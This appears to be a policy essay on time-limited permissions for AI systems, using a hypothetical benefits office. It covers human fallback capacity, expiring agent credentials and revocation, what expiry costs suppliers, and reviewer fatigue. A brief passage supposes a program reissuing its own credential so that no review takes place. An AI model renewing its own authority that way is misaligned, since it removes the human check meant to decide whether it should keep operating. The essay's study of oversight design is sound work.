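The office can fall back on its ten remaining caseworkers. If each experienced caseworker can train two recruits in three months, and the recruits can then train others, ten people become 30 after three months and 90 after six. With only two caseworkers left, the office would have 54 after nine months and need almost a year to get back to 90. With none, it would have nobody to teach the first recruits. The few people who stay therefore make a large difference, though real training would probably take longer than three months.

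If a caseworker costs $80,000 a year, keeping ten costs $800,000, or one eighth of the $6.4 million the office saves on the other 80. Those ten make 2,500 decisions a year and provide half of the comparison the panel needs.

These caseworkers should get a random sample of claims, so that they see the ordinary mix. An office would be tempted to let the system decide the easy claims and send caseworkers only the difficult ones, but *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who handle only unusual cases lose the routine experience that helps them judge those cases well. It suggests deliberately giving people some work that an AI could do, and points out that junior staff learn from simple tasks.

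The caseworkers must also reach their own decisions before they see what the system would have done. If they copy the system, the office will still employ ten people but have much less fallback capacity than it expects, and the panel's comparison will miss errors that both groups share.

### Proposals for AI permissions that expire

Computer scientists have proposed several ways to make an AI system's permissions end automatically. Most of the proposals concern AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf by using other software.

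*Overlaying Governance* (2026) defines "temporal delegation" as authority that is valid only for a set period. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of a user, Alice, who lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between a set start and end time. Her permission is a digital credential that expires at the end time, and she can cancel it earlier if the agent misbehaves.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes giving agents standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse. In higher-stakes fields such as healthcare, agents would get access only for the length of one task, sometimes with a person's approval. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that users should know how long an agent's access will last, and that cancelling that access should stop any automated action still waiting to run. In the benefits office, once the system's permission ended, it could not send a batch of denials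 it had already prepared.

Agents can pass work to other agents, which complicates expiry. Suppose the benefits system and the state pension office both use a second agent to summarize medical records. When the benefits permission ends, that agent should stop working on disability claims, but the pension office still needs it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a method called VERA, which maps who has authorized whom and lets a shared agent keep its access while at least one independent authorization remains valid.

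These mechanisms would make the benefits permission much harder to ignore than the Pentagon's directive, which stayed in use after its expiry date. The system needs a credential to open claims in the office's database. If the state auditor issues one that expires when the permission does, the system will lose access on time even if everyone forgets the date. The transition would need a second credential that allows only approvals.

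A credential can enforce an expiry date, but a program could issue a new one every two years without anyone reviewing whether the system still deserves renewal. The proposals mainly address whether an agent has valid authority at a particular moment, so the panel, the evidence and the vote have to be arranged separately.

### Investment, interruptions and tired reviewers

An expiry date can deter a supplier from building a system if the term is too short for it to recover its investment. Suppose the supplier must spend $3 million before it starts and then earns $2 million a year after running costs. It would recover its investment in a two-year term even without a renewal, but a one-year term would leave it $1 million short.

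If the best term for catching harm is too short for the supplier, the office can pay part of the set-up cost at the start. Promising compensation if the committee refuses renewal would be worse, because the office would then have to pay for every refusal. The office can also reduce the supplier's uncertainty by publishing the standard for renewal in advance. It should still expect to deter some suppliers, but it doesn't need those that doubt their systems will pass an honest review.

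Expiry can also interrupt a service that people depend on. The transition clause limits this by letting the system go on approving, after the permission ends, the 12,000 claims a year that it would have approved anyway. Caseworkers take over the other 8,000, on top of their usual 2,500. A backlog of about 2,750 claims builds up during the six months it takes to train new staff. With 90 caseworkers, and the system still approving claims, the office clears the backlog in just under three more months, so the transition period in the example is nine months.

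Some claimants would still wait months for a decision, and longer if training takes caseworkers away from claims. The system might approve people who don't qualify, so the panel should measure wrongful approvals too. But the system's wrongful denials would stop on the expiry date. Section 702's transition clause, which also turned out to last nine months, kept the surveillance in force throughout.

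Reviewer exhaustion is the hardest of these problems to solve, because a review that is practical for one system may be impossible to repeat for 60. If the office had 60 AI tools on two-year terms, it would face 30 renewals a year. At 500 hours each, the reviews would take 15,000 hours a year, the work of eight or nine people.

Research on access reviews suggests that this worry is realistic. Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov, in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, interviewed reviewers and found that the scale and frequency of reviews were among the main difficulties. According to Baumer and colleagues, some organizations hold reviews every quarter, although the rules require only one a year, because they expect some reviews to fail when too few managers take part. *Intelligent AI Delegation* similarly warns that people asked too often to check an AI agent's work may start to approve it without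 much thought.

The office can reserve full reviews for the systems that matter most. If only four of its 60 tools make serious decisions about people, reviewing those four in full takes about 1,000 hours a year. Permission for each of the others, such as a program that sorts mail, could end automatically if nobody has used the tool for three months, and otherwise renew after a short check. Similarly, ISACA's *Rethinking User Access Certifications* suggests that periodic human reviews of employees' access to computer systems may not be worthwhile where software already grants and removes that access automatically.

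The office will be tempted to call a tool minor to avoid a full review, and a minor tool can become important as staff rely on it more. For example, the mail program might begin to decide which claims are urgent. The state auditor could therefore pick two of the 56 minor tools at random each year and review them in full, which would add another 1,000 hours.
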